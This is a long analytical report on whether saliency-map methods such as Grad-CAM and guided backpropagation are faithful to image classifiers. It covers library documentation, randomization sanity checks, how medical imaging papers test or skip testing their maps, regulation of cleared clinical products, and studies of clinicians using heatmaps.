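The same thing happens in a network without ReLUs, such as EfficientDet-D0. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* notes that guided backpropagation makes sense for models with ReLUs, but the code doesn't stop a user from applying it to other models and publishing the result as guided backpropagation without noticing. Captum's longer guide, *Algorithm Descriptions*, explains how the guided rule works and links to the original paper, but it doesn't mention the failed tests either.

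Captum's rules for new methods partly explain why a failed test matters so little. Popularity is a primary factor, and the usual baseline is 20 citations or 100 copies of the code on GitHub. Grad-CAM has about 20,000 citations. Captum's developers also prefer methods with a strong theoretical justification, warn that visual comparisons "can be deceptive", and expect contributors to document any limitations. But the rules refer to a design proposal for methods that arrived in November 2020, so the current version was probably written after Captum had added guided backpropagation.

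Using popularity as a criterion also makes a method's success partly self-sustaining. Researchers use the methods a library offers and cite them in their papers, and those citations become a reason to keep the methods. XAITK's *Why Contribute?*, the contributor guide for another collection of explanation tools, includes a form with a question about known failure modes. Failed sanity checks would be an obvious answer for guided backpropagation.

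### One user's path from import to overlay

Suppose a doctoral student has trained a ResNet-50 to classify chest X-rays and wants a figure for a paper. The student installs pytorch-grad-cam and adapts the example on its front page, which uses a ResNet-50 trained on photographs. This takes about ten lines of code.

| Step | A check or warning that would fit | In the instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| Load the trained network | Load a copy with random weights for comparison | No |
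| Choose a layer | Explain where the averaging flaw can arise | No |
| Choose a category | Compare the maps for two categories | Yes, as example pictures |
| Compute the Grad-CAM map | Score the map by removing pixels | Yes, in a later section |
| Multiply it by guided backpropagation | Report the failed sanity checks | No |
| Lay the map over the image | Explain that a good overlap doesn't prove faithfulness | No |

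For a ResNet-50, the instructions suggest the last convolutional stage, where the averaging flaw can't arise. They also recommend the last feature layer for VGG-16, but that choice is less safe. Users who aren't sure which layer to use can pass several, and the software averages the maps. This may bring in earlier layers, where the flaw can arise even in a ResNet.

Users can smooth an untidy map. One option flips the image and changes its brightness, then averages the resulting maps, which takes six times as long and centers the highlighted area better on the object. Another removes noise. The heading for these options includes the phrase "nice looking CAMs", and their stated aim is to make the maps fit the objects better. A better fit makes a map more plausible and perhaps improves localization, but if the network relies on a hospital marker, a faithful map should highlight the marker. The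 instructions don't suggest checking whether the smoothed map is still faithful.

A basic model randomization test would need very little extra code. The student could create the same ResNet-50 without its trained weights, rerun the remaining lines and compare the two maps. The instructions include no such example, although the test would be particularly useful for the guided backpropagation code further down the page.

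Other developers have encouraged users to rely on how maps look. In a launch post for tf-explain, Theodo recommended checking whether a method's output looks reasonable during the first three epochs (passes through the training data), because this could save hours of failed training. A strange map may reveal a mistake early, but a reasonable-looking one is weak evidence that training is going well, since some methods produce reasonable-looking maps from networks that have learned nothing.

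### Tests that come with the libraries

Users of pytorch-grad-cam can already test their maps without installing anything else. The package includes Remove and Debias (ROAD), a deletion test that fills in the removed pixels from their neighbors instead of leaving black squares. Its combined score compares the change in the network's confidence after removing the least relevant pixels, $\Delta_{\text{least}}$, with the change after removing the most relevant ones, $\Delta_{\text{most}}$:

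$$\text{score} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{least}} - \Delta_{\text{most}}}{2}$$

If the network's confidence in "pneumonia" changes by −0.05 in the first case and −0.45 in the second, the score is (−0.05 + 0.45)/2 = 0.20. A map that ranked the pixels at random would score about zero. The software can average the score over several cutoffs, such as removing 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels. A good score shows that the highlighted pixels affect the network's output, but the randomization tests are still needed because a method that merely traces prominent objects may also score well.

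Captum has included two measures of its own since November 2020. Infidelity compares the change in score that a map predicts with the change that actually occurs. If $\Phi$ is the map, $I$ a random change to the image $x$, and $S$ the class score, then

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^T\Phi - \big(S(x) - S(x - I)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

If both inputs to the classifier $3x_1 - x_2$ fall by 1, its score falls by 2. The gradient map (3, −1) predicts this fall, so its error is zero. The map (3, 0), which omits the negative value, predicts a fall of 3, so its squared error is 1. Infidelity can therefore detect when a map discards evidence against a class.

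Captum's other measure, sensitivity, is how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. Low sensitivity is usually desirable, but a program that returned the same picture for every image would get a perfect score of zero. Guided backpropagation could score well in the same way, since its map hardly changed when Nie and colleagues altered a panda photograph.

Neither measure is a randomization test. In November 2020, however, Captum's developers addressed one of the 2018 results. For most methods that multiply gradients by the image, they added an option to turn off this multiplication, which allows the comparison that Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommended in 2021.

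Some tools include the sanity checks. AutoTimm's *Explanation Quality Metrics* offers them alongside measures of faithfulness, sensitivity and localization. Users supply a trained network and a saliency method, so they don't have to program the tests. Quantus, the evaluation library that includes the revised randomization tests of Hedström and colleagues, covers many more measures. The *Tutorial INVICTA Spring School 2024* (2024) warns that these measures often give conflicting results, and teaches users to test them with a companion library, MetaQuantus. That is sensible for research on explanations, but most people probably won't do it for one figure in a paper on pneumonia.

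The clearest warning about guided backpropagation is in a June 2020 example from the makers of MATLAB, a commercial programming environment. ecosyste.ms' *Sanity checks for comparing gradient attribution maps* describes how they applied plain gradients, guided backpropagation and the deconvnet to a photograph of a Tibetan terrier, randomized part of the network and compared the maps. Only the plain gradient map changed much, and they concluded that the other two methods might not be useful for understanding a network's decisions.

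This agrees with the 2018 result, but the example is weak evidence by itself. It randomizes at most two convolutional layers, both near the output, and leaves the earlier layers trained. As Binder and colleagues argued, a faithful map may look much the same in that situation. Users who copy the example should randomize the whole network before they reject a method.

Training courses also cover the sanity checks. In a lesson on chest X-rays, ORNL asks students whether the maps seem clinically meaningful and suggests that highlights around the lungs could mean the network has learned useful features. The lesson then covers the sanity checks. *When Explanations Lie*, a tutorial for the medical imaging conference MICCAI, lets students run the checks in a web browser and also covers shortcuts. Its subtitle recommends stress-testing saliency maps "before clinical deployment".

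### What stars and downloads show

GitHub users can star a project to bookmark it. The libraries that make saliency maps have far more stars than the MATLAB example that tests such maps.

| Project | Stars | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| pytorch-grad-cam | 12,875 | June 2026 |
| Captum | 5,388 | April 2026 |
| tf-explain | 1,026 | May 2025 |
| MATLAB example | 4 | March 2025 |

SourcePulse's *pytorch-grad-cam* recorded 12,313 stars for pytorch-grad-cam in November 2025, and the figure has risen since. The gap between it and the figure for the MATLAB example exaggerates the neglect of testing, because a small example in a commercial language was unlikely to attract thousands of users. Stars also accumulate over the years, and few people remove them when they stop using a project.

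Download counts are closer to actual use, but they are also imperfect. Anaconda's *captum* page lists 226,214 downloads for version 0.6.0 by January 2026, compared with 38,426 for version 0.7.0 and 5,389 for version 0.8.0. The older versions had more time to accumulate downloads, so this doesn't prove that most people still use them. Automated systems may also download the same package repeatedly. The figures cover only Anaconda's copies, while the installation instructions on Captum's front page use a different tool, pip.

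Neither number measures which methods people run. Someone who downloads Captum to explain a language model counts the same as someone who makes guided backpropagation maps of mammograms. Nor do the numbers measure whether people run the tests, since everyone who installs pytorch-grad-cam gets ROAD whether or not they use it. Most of the papers in Wall and colleagues' audit used Grad-CAM only to make pictures, which suggests that few people use ROAD, though not all of those papers used this library.

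### The case for keeping a failed method

Maintainers have good reasons to keep guided backpropagation. Captum's developers want to let researchers compare new methods with existing ones, and pytorch-grad-cam also aims to serve as a benchmark. *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* explains that all of the library's methods work in the same way, so it is easy to switch between them. This helps a researcher who wants to show that a new method passes a test guided backpropagation fails. Adebayo and colleagues themselves needed guided backpropagation for their 2022 experiments.

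Removing a method can also break other people's software. The foxai library relies on Captum's code for guided backpropagation. If Captum's developers deleted the method, foxai's users would get an error after the next update, even if they only wanted to reproduce an old figure.

The need to reproduce old results is a weaker argument, because earlier versions of a library usually remain available. When Captum's developers retired Captum Insights, an interactive tool for viewing maps, they told users where to find its code in version 0.8.0. However, old code may stop working with new software. Captum 0.9.0 requires recent versions of Python and PyTorch, and a researcher who needs those may not be able to install a Captum release from 2020 alongside them.

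None of these reasons counts against a warning, since a few sentences in the documentation would not break software or prevent comparisons. Warnings about disputed research do need updating, and guided backpropagation does respond to some networks and tasks. Maintainers could still add a short note that its maps sometimes look the same for a network with random weights, and recommend testing before use.

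Captum already uses errors and warnings to alert users to technical problems. Since version 0.6.0, it has raised an error when someone applies layer-wise relevance propagation to a network that uses the same module more than once. Its developers have also used warnings to announce changes to the names of some settings. A user who runs guided backpropagation gets a message about temporary hooks but has to look elsewhere to learn about the sanity checks.

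## Use and testing in medical imaging papers

Systematic reviews, unlike download counts, can show which saliency methods medical researchers use and whether they test them. Reviewers search databases with fixed terms and record the same facts about every paper that meets their criteria. In the papers covered by the 2026 reviews, Grad-CAM is very common and tests of faithfulness are rare. Researchers ran the sanity checks in a few papers, and in two of these they dropped a saliency method because of the result.

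### Which methods the papers use

*Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviews 61 papers that apply AI to dental images and explain its output. The papers came from a search of six databases and Google Scholar in April and May 2026. Some papers used more than one explanation method, for a total of 76 uses. Grad-CAM was the most common, with 36 papers (59%) using it. Nine papers used attention maps, which display the attention weights inside a network, and six used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features.

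*Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, 2026) covers 371 papers on scans, X-rays and ultrasound. In 163 of them, the main explanation was a picture made after training, and 73 of these used Grad-CAM or its predecessor CAM. SHAP, the main alternative, was more common than Grad-CAM on CT scans (50 papers against 29), and in some years methods of its kind were more common than visual ones overall. A future drop in Grad-CAM's share could therefore reflect competition from SHAP rather than the published critiques.

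*A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* (Goodmaker, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) covered 127 papers on classifying ordinary photographs of the mouth. Of these, 47 used an explanation method and 31 used Grad-CAM. One person selected all the papers, and nobody checked the selection.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026), the smallest review, covers 14 papers. Five relied mainly on saliency maps or similar methods applied after training, and six used networks designed to be interpretable.

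| Field | Last search | Papers | Use of saliency maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dental imaging | May 2026 | 61, from 2022 to 2026 | Grad-CAM in 36 |
| Cancer imaging | October 20, 2025 | 371, from 2017 to 2024 | Grad-CAM or CAM in at least 73 |
| Oral cancer photography | October 28, 2025 | 127, from 2015 to 2025 | Grad-CAM in 31 |
| Mammography | January 15, 2026 | 14, from 2018 to 2025 | Saliency or similar methods in 5 |

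*Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* attributes Grad-CAM's frequent use to how easy it is to visualize. Pesapane and colleagues point out that researchers can add it to an existing network with very little work.

Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM don't appear in the dental or mammography reviews' lists of methods. Medical researchers may have dropped them because of the failed sanity checks, but Grad-CAM's convenience would explain the absence equally well. The dental papers can't show whether use fell after the sanity checks, because they all appeared at least three years later. A few entries also list only "saliency maps", which could include guided backpropagation.

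HiResCAM is also missing from both lists, even though medical papers often use VGG networks and networks with modified final layers, in which Grad-CAM's averaging flaw can arise.

### How the papers check their maps

Researchers in 56 of the 61 dental papers checked in some way whether the highlighted anatomy made sense. None tested faithfulness, which Al-Hammad and colleagues define as whether an explanation corresponds to the model's predictive behavior. Visual inspection of the maps was the main form of evaluation in 27 papers and expert review in 12, while only six measured overlap with marked lesions or regions.

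Eight more papers used other numerical measures, such as the distribution of saliency scores, but these didn't test whether the maps matched the network's behavior. The count of zero papers that tested this may be slightly too low. Two papers evaluated their explanations by ablation, which can mean removing parts of the image or parts of the network. Two others made occlusion maps as well as Grad-CAM maps. An occlusion map shows how the output changes when parts of the image are covered, so comparing it with the Grad-CAM map would be an informal test of faithfulness. Even if all four papers counted, 57 of the 61 would still have no such test.

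Validation appears to be more common in cancer imaging, although Fotopoulos found no validation of the explanation in 178 of the 371 papers. Of the 193 papers with some validation, 104 relied on experts or users, 74 on a mixture of methods, ten on quantitative metrics and eight on agreement with clinical knowledge, with a few papers in more than one group. However, the experts typically assessed only plausibility, meaning whether an explanation looked reasonable.

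The metrics in the ten quantitative papers, such as the area under the ROC curve, generally measured the network's predictions rather than its explanations. Replacing all of a network's heatmaps with random pictures would not change its area under the curve. Some of the 74 mixed papers probably did measure the explanations, but one example that Fotopoulos gives combines the network's predictive performance with feedback from readers. The number of papers that tested faithfulness could therefore be higher or lower than ten.

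Mammography researchers seem to do more testing. Pesapane and colleagues sorted the 14 papers into four tiers. Five papers offered only plausible-looking explanations, seven measured the explanations on their own data, and two also examined them on data from elsewhere. None reached the top tier, which requires studying whether the explanations help radiologists.

Most of these measurements still concerned localization or consistency, and none of the metrics in the review's tables is a randomization test. In the one paper that compared saliency methods directly, Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the radiologists' box 41% of the time, versus 30% and 35% for two of its variants.

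Localization can also be the wrong target, because some mammography networks predict who will develop cancer years later from images that may not yet show a lesion. Pesapane and colleagues describe research in which one such network's maps resembled lesion detection for cancers about a year away, but reflected general features of the breast for cancers more than three years away. If the network uses breast density to predict cancers years away, a faithful map should cover much of the breast and would score badly on overlap.

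Some researchers who build these systems see the problem. *StoneXAI-Net*, a 2026 paper on kidney stones in CT scans, states that in its field "the explanation is demonstrated rather than assessed".

### Why the reviews cannot be pooled

The combined rate of testing for the 446 papers in the dental, cancer and mammography reviews depends almost entirely on what counts as a test. The rate is 4% (0 + 10 + 9 = 19 papers) with the strictest category in each review, and 58% (56 + 193 + 9 = 258 papers) with the loosest category in the dental and cancer reviews. The 4% figure also mixes nine mammography papers that measured their explanations with ten cancer papers that mostly measured their predictions.

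The reviews also used different inclusion criteria. The dental, cancer and mammography reviews include only papers with an explanation, while the oral cancer review includes any paper that classifies the photographs. In that review, Grad-CAM is used in 24% of all papers but 66% of those that include an explanation. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found explanations to be rarer still, with only 40 of 213 papers using any explanation method. Pooling such reviews would make Grad-CAM look unpopular in fields where the reviewers searched more broadly.

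Two reviews of the same kind of image can include different papers. Fotopoulos counted 46 mammography papers up to the end of 2024, while Pesapane and colleagues counted 14 up to January 2026, partly because they excluded conference papers. The two reviews probably share some papers, so adding their totals would count those twice.

The papers within a review are also not fully independent. In the oral cancer review, 27 of the 127 papers used the same public collection of 131 photographs, which has no patient identifiers. A weakness in that collection could affect all 27 papers.

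Pesapane and colleagues chose not to pool results even within their own review, because its 14 papers differed in clinical task, purpose of explanation, detail of expert markings and metrics. In *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, Fayaz, Hagsong and colleagues (2026) also name the lack of standardized evaluation frameworks as a key challenge for medical imaging as a whole. Until researchers agree on what to measure, comparisons within a single review are safer than comparisons between reviews.

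### Whether testing has become more common

The dental review lists the year and main type of evaluation for every paper, which allows such a comparison. The last column below counts papers whose main evaluation was overlap with marked regions, another numerical measure or an ablation.

| Year | Dental papers | With a measurement or ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4 | 3 |
| 2023 | 10 | 4 |
| 2024 | 12 | 4 |
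| 2025 | 19 | 3 |
| 2026, to May | 16 | 2 |

The share of papers with such a check fell from 50% in 2022 and 2023 to 14% in 2025 and 2026. The number of papers with one stayed at three or four a year up to 2025, while the total number of papers grew almost fivefold. Perhaps a small group of researchers keeps measuring its explanations while newcomers add a heatmap without testing it. But the numbers are small, and the table records only one type of evaluation per paper, so it may omit a measurement that accompanied an expert review.

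In the mammography review, four of six papers from 2024 measured their explanations, as did four of six from 2025. It has only two earlier papers, too few to show a trend. The cancer review doesn't break down validation by year, and more than half of its papers come from 2024.

*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (Sigut, Fumero and colleagues, 2023) discussed, less systematically, earlier papers that used saliency maps to explain the diagnosis of glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve. The results were similar. Most of these papers only showed heatmaps for a few example images, and none thoroughly analyzed whether the maps were reliable. This evidence doesn't suggest that testing has become more common in the 2020s, and it can't show whether testing was even rarer before the sanity checks appeared in 2018.

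### Papers that ran the randomization tests

Unlike the earlier glaucoma papers, Sigut and colleagues tested the saliency methods they used. They trained 20 networks, five for each of four architectures, to detect glaucoma in photographs of the back of the eye. They applied nine saliency methods, including guided backpropagation, and ran both the model and the label randomization tests on 148 images.

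Sigut and colleagues compared regions instead of single pixels. Doctors divide the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, into six sectors, and the researchers treated the background as a seventh. They kept the pixels with values of at least 75% of a map's maximum and scored each sector by the fraction of those pixels it contained. They then calculated the rank correlation between the sector scores before and after randomization.

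All nine methods passed the model randomization test, with correlations no higher than about 0.25. For the label test, Sigut and colleagues switched the labels of a random half of the training images and retrained the networks. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, this left the labels with no information about the disease. Guided backpropagation still had median correlations close to or above 0.50 for two of the four architectures, and some reached 0.75. Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that doesn't use gradients, also had high correlations.

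In a clear case of correction, Sigut and colleagues tested guided backpropagation on their own networks, then dropped it and the other method from the rest of the study. They also noted that guided backpropagation had already failed in tests by Adebayo and colleagues.

The networks' training may explain why guided backpropagation passed one test and failed the other. All the networks started from weights learned on ImageNet photographs, and later training changed those weights only in small steps. The early filters were therefore probably similar in the networks trained on true and false labels. Nie and colleagues showed that guided backpropagation depends mainly on those filters. The model randomization test replaced the filters with random values, so the maps changed.

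Many medical researchers start from ImageNet weights. If they run only a model randomization test, guided backpropagation can look acceptable even if its maps contain little information about what the network learned from the medical images.

Sigut and colleagues also had reservations about the seven remaining methods. The methods often produced conflicting maps for the same network, and the highlighted regions often weren't the ones doctors use to diagnose glaucoma. The researchers concluded that the maps are usually difficult to interpret and may be of limited use as explanations for this task.

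*Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* (Valerio and Ticona, 2026) is the other paper in which a test changed the choice of method. It used six networks already trained on other images and trained only a small final classifier on top of each. It used Grad-CAM to make maps for the three convolutional networks. For the three transformers, it used LeGrad, a saliency method for transformers, and a method that multiplied activations by their gradients, much as HiResCAM does.

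Valerio and Ticona used 24 images to test randomizing the final classifier and 12 to test randomizing the network itself, block by block. These samples are small, but they had good reference points. They had trained 25 copies of each final classifier, and maps from one half of the copies correlated with maps from the other half at 0.950 or higher. This shows how similar two maps should be when nothing important has changed. As a reference for low similarity, they compared maps of different images with the same diagnosis.

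Grad-CAM and the activation maps passed easily. Randomizing the final classifier reduced the correlations between the new maps and the originals to between 0.025 and 0.191. Randomizing only the last block of the network reduced them to 0.105 or less.

LeGrad's maps hardly changed after the networks' last block was randomized, with correlations between 0.938 and 0.958. Binder and colleagues had warned that an unchanged map may be faithful if the network's behavior hardly changed. In this test, the randomized networks gave a different diagnosis for four to eight of the 12 images, so their behavior had changed a lot. Valerio and Ticona therefore used the activation maps instead of LeGrad in their published figure.

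When every block was randomized, LeGrad's correlations also fell close to zero. LeGrad would therefore have passed a test like Sigut and colleagues', which compared only the trained network with a completely random one. Randomizing one block at a time takes little extra work and can reveal that a method doesn't respond to the layers closest to the decision.

Valerio and Ticona also limited their claims for the maps that passed. They call passing "a weak guarantee" and say that nothing in their study shows that the maps locate lesions. Their caution was justified, because a simple classifier given each photograph as a grid of only 16 colored blocks still recognized 65% of the foot-and-mouth cases. No blister is visible at that resolution, so the classifier must have used something else, such as how people had framed the photograph. The six networks could have used the same shortcut, and a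 randomization test can't rule that out.

### Tests that left the choice of method unchanged

*Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* (Ouerhani, Hadidi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more limited sanity check. The researchers trained three networks, VGG-19, ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V2, on chest X-rays of children. For each network, they made Grad-CAM maps of four correctly classified images and randomized selected convolutional layers from the top down. They said they used so few images because of the computation required. But a Grad-CAM map takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network, so testing a few hundred images should have been feasible.

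The structural similarity between the original and randomized maps ranged from 0.09 to 0.48 for VGG-19 and from 0.05 to 0.43 for MobileNet-V2. For ResNet-50 it started at about 0.5 and fell below 0.15. Ouerhani and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM had passed and kept it. The similarity did drop, but they didn't compare it with a reference such as the similarity between two different patients' maps. Without one, it is hard to say whether 0.5 is low. A value of 0.5 would have been too high to pass Arun and colleagues' test on pneumothorax, which used that comparison.

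The VGG-19 result is also limited because Ouerhani and colleagues froze all of the network's convolutional layers, so those layers contained only what they had learned from ImageNet photographs. Randomizing them shows that the heatmap depends on those weights, but not that it depends on anything the network learned about pneumonia. A label randomization test would have addressed this directly.

Passing a sanity check also doesn't rule out Grad-CAM's averaging flaw. Ouerhani and colleagues replaced the usual final layers of all three networks with a new classifier that takes every position in the last feature maps as a separate input. This lets the gradients differ between positions, even in the ResNet-50, so the flaw can arise. HiResCAM would have been a sensible comparison.

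The heatmaps don't explain the paper's main result, either. The most accurate classifier (97.59%) combined selected features from VGG-19 and MobileNet-V2 and passed them to a separate support vector machine. The heatmaps show what influenced each network on its own, but not which of those features the final classifier relied on. Yet in their list of contributions, Ouerhani and colleagues present the sanity checks as a way to verify that the explanations faithfully reflect the model's decisions.

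In *LAYER*, Zeng, Perti and colleagues (2025) tested only their own method. They trained a network to detect a type of lower back pain in three-dimensional ultrasound scans of 113 people. To find out which tissues mattered, they hid one of six layers, such as fat or muscle, and measured how much the network's output changed. When they gave the network random weights, the average score fell from 0.125 to 0.0000845.

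That is a drop of more than a thousandfold in the average size of the scores, but it is weak evidence that their pattern changed. Suppose three tissues score 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 with the trained network and 0.0004, 0.0002 and 0.0001 with the random one. The average falls by a factor of 1,000, but the ranking stays the same, and heatmaps scaled to their own maximum would be identical. A rank correlation between the two sets of scores would have been more informative.

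Zeng and colleagues didn't run the randomization test on Grad-CAM. They compared it with their own method using insertion and deletion tests, and their method did better. This comparison favored their method from the start, because both their method and the deletion test measure the effect of removing tissues. The result supports using their method to rank whole tissues, but provides little evidence about how faithful Grad-CAM is at a finer scale.

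| Paper | Saliency methods tested | Randomization | Methods dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigut and colleagues | Nine | All weights; training labels | Guided backpropagation, Score-CAM |
| Valerio and Ticona | Grad-CAM, activation maps, LeGrad | Final classifier; network block by block | LeGrad, from the published figure |
| Ouerhani and colleagues | Grad-CAM | Selected layers from the top down | None |
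| Zeng and colleagues | Their own | All weights | None |

The researchers who tested several methods had an alternative when one failed. Those who tested only one had a reason to accept a weak pass, because if the method failed they would have had to find a replacement or publish without an explanation. Four papers are too few to establish a pattern, but medical researchers could easily avoid this problem by testing two or three methods from the start.

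Some researchers test their maps without randomization. *Explainable multi-modal deep learning for transparent cancer diagnosis* (2026) masked the regions that Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, highlighted most strongly and measured how much the network's confidence fell. This tests faithfulness more directly than a randomization test, although the result can depend on what replaces the masked pixels.

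They also added slight noise to the images and checked that the maps stayed similar. On its own, that check could favor guided backpropagation, because its maps tend to stay the same even when the network's decision changes.

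## Use in clinical products and in model audits

Few saliency maps in research papers are used in patient care. Of the 371 cancer imaging papers that Fotopoulos reviewed, 45 (12%) reported connecting the AI to a decision support system, and few of those systems went into clinical use. The products that regulators have authorized for sale are a better guide to what doctors see.

Developers and researchers also use saliency maps to audit models for shortcuts, bias or errors. A failed sanity check matters a great deal in an audit because the auditor wants to know what the network learned.

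### Heatmaps in cleared products

*The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) used public summaries to catalogue 104 AI products for interpreting medical images that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. Most (59%) were triage devices, which flag urgent cases so that a doctor reads them sooner but don't mark anything on the image. For example, one product that flags possible pneumothorax on chest X-rays is "not intended to direct attention to specific portions of an image", according to its FDA file, republished by Innolitics.

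These products therefore most often gave no explanation. Those that did usually showed the location of a finding. Five products described a finding in words, five gave measurements, and one displayed similar images from its training data. But McNamara and colleagues counted boxes and heatmaps together as localization, so their figures don't show how many products display a heatmap, let alone a saliency map.

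A box on a medical image usually comes from a detector, a network that developers train on experts' markings. A typical example is ChestView US, which, according to Innolitics, draws boxes on chest X-rays and labels each one with a finding, such as "nodule" or "consolidation". The box is the network's answer, so a misplaced box is a wrong answer, whereas a saliency map is supposed to explain an answer and can be wrong even if the answer is right.

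Some products display colored maps that look like saliency maps but aren't. Avenda Health's prostate software combines MRI scans with biopsy results and other clinical data to make a "cancer map" (the term used in Innolitics' copy of the file), which gives each voxel, or 3D pixel, a probability of containing significant cancer. Anyone with tissue samples can check these probabilities, since about 70% of the voxels given a probability of 0.7 should contain significant cancer. A Grad-CAM value of 0.7 isn't a probability and usually means only that a region scored 70% as high as the map's maximum.

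| Product | What the doctor sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax triage device | A flag on the case | The classifier's prediction |
| ChestView US | Labeled boxes | A trained detector |
| Avenda Health's software | A probability for each voxel | The model's prediction |

Saliency maps seem to be in clinical use. In an article on research by Saporta and colleagues, AuntMinnie reported that developers had built them into various imaging algorithms and that clinical practices were using them for quality assurance of chest X-ray models. The article does not name any product, clinic or method. There appears to be no public count of cleared products that use Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or any other saliency method.

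Public files may never show whether the sanity checks changed which saliency methods companies use. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* warns that the summaries omit most of the information a manufacturer may submit. A company could have dropped guided backpropagation because of the checks, or kept it, without either decision appearing in a public document.

### What US and EU rules ask for

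The FDA says it reviews a device's overall safety and effectiveness, including whether the manufacturer's studies suit the intended use, but much of the published evidence concerns accuracy. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US rules for radiology devices, lists sensitivity and positive predictive value among the key measures the FDA evaluated for recent products.

The evidence for Lung-CAD, which the FDA's file describes as software that looks for overinflated lungs on chest X-rays, includes a reader study and a test of the software alone. In the reader study, doctors read 244 cases with and without the software, and Innolitics reports that the area under the ROC curve was 0.0632 higher with it. Tested alone on 5,000 cases, the software had a sensitivity of 0.898 and a specificity of 0.894. For ChestView US, Innolitics reports that the area under the curve rose by 0.158 for emergency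 physicians and 0.057 for radiologists.

A study of this kind tests the doctor and the software together. A heatmap that badly misled doctors would probably lower their accuracy, and the manufacturer might notice. But a heatmap that was unrelated to the network and that doctors ignored would not change the result. For triage devices there is usually less evidence about the heatmap, because the core study for clearance measures only how well the software performs by itself.

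In the European Union, a medical AI product needs a CE mark, which shows that it complies with the Medical Device Regulation. *How AI should be used in radiology* (2024) counts over 200 radiology products with one. Under the regulation, the manufacturer defines a product's intended purpose through its label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. A company that says its heatmap shows where the disease is should therefore have evidence of localization, while one that says it shows why the network reached its answer should have evidence of faithfulness.

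The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a duty of transparency for high-risk AI, which, as Fotopoulos explains, includes AI in products for diagnosing cancer. Such a system must be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply clear instructions, manage risks throughout the product's life and allow for human oversight. A company could perhaps meet the transparency duty without a heatmap, by explaining what a score of 80 means and for which patients the software does badly.

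Neither the FDA's description of its review nor the EU duties that Fotopoulos lists include a test of faithfulness. The FDA could still have asked individual companies for one, and the public summaries omit so much that the request might not appear in them. But nothing in either description requires a company to run even a model randomization test before adding a Grad-CAM overlay.

Clinical AI devices often lack more basic evidence too. Fotopoulos cites an earlier review that found 717 radiology devices among more than 900 AI devices with FDA authorization. Only 33 of the 717 (5%) had been tested prospectively, meaning that researchers planned the test before collecting new cases, and only 56 (8%) had been tested with a human user.

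### Whether heatmaps help doctors

An unfaithful heatmap can still be useful. It could draw a radiologist's attention to a small nodule even if the network based its answer on something else. It could also make a wrong answer more convincing. Even without a heatmap, software can encourage automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without enough checking. The FDA has reminded doctors that triage software for blocked brain arteries cannot rule out a blockage.

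An experiment on heatmaps needs at least three conditions: the doctor alone, the doctor with the AI's answer, and the doctor with both the answer and the heatmap. Without the second condition, the experiment can't separate the effect of the heatmap from the effect of the AI's answer. The AI should also be wrong in some cases, or the experiment can't measure over-reliance.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with all three conditions. The experiment tested 35 neurosurgeons and used SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image.

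| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neurosurgeons alone | 82.5% |
| With the AI's answer | 87.7% |
| With the answer and a SmoothGrad map | 88.5% |

The answer alone raised the score by 5.2 percentage points, and the map added another 0.8, which could easily be due to chance. The explanation also did some harm that doesn't show in the average, because 31% of the changes it prompted were wrong.

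That experiment is one of 51 in the review by Ud Din and colleagues, who searched five databases up to November 2025 for research in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging AI. They excluded 90 other papers after reading them in full because no health professional had judged the explanations. Saliency maps and similar methods often improved clinicians' opinions of the AI, but their effect on decisions and automation bias was less clear. Results were somewhat better for explanations that showed similar cases or used medical concepts. Only 12 of the 51 papers appeared in journals written mainly for practicing clinicians, so many doctors have probably never seen this research.

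The conditions of an experiment can also limit how well its results apply to hospitals. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) compared forms of AI feedback among radiographers and students, and included cases in which the AI was wrong. The participants' accuracy was lower than expected. They used their own devices instead of clinical screens and saw the images of each examination one at a time. People who can't see an image well may rely on the AI more than they would at work.

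### Eye specialists and guided backpropagation

Many evaluations rely only on clinicians' opinions of the maps. In one, 14 clinicians rated maps from 13 explanation methods for optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which use light to image the layers of the retina. Deep Taylor came first, with a median rating of 3.85 out of 5, and guided backpropagation came second, ahead of SHAP. The highest-rated methods highlighted structures that eye doctors look for, such as pockets of fluid and bumps in the pigment layer.

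In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) randomized VGG-16 from the top layer down and compared the maps of about 15 methods. The two winners, guided backpropagation and Deep Taylor, were both among the methods whose maps hardly responded to the weights of the higher layers. Both keep mainly positive contributions as they work down through the network.

The clinicians probably preferred guided backpropagation because it tends to reproduce the prominent structures of an image, which in a retinal scan include the ones a doctor wants to see. Their high rating is therefore good evidence that the maps are plausible, but almost no evidence that they are faithful to the model. The failed sanity check doesn't prove that the retinal maps were unfaithful either, because Adebayo and colleagues tested a different network, on photographs.

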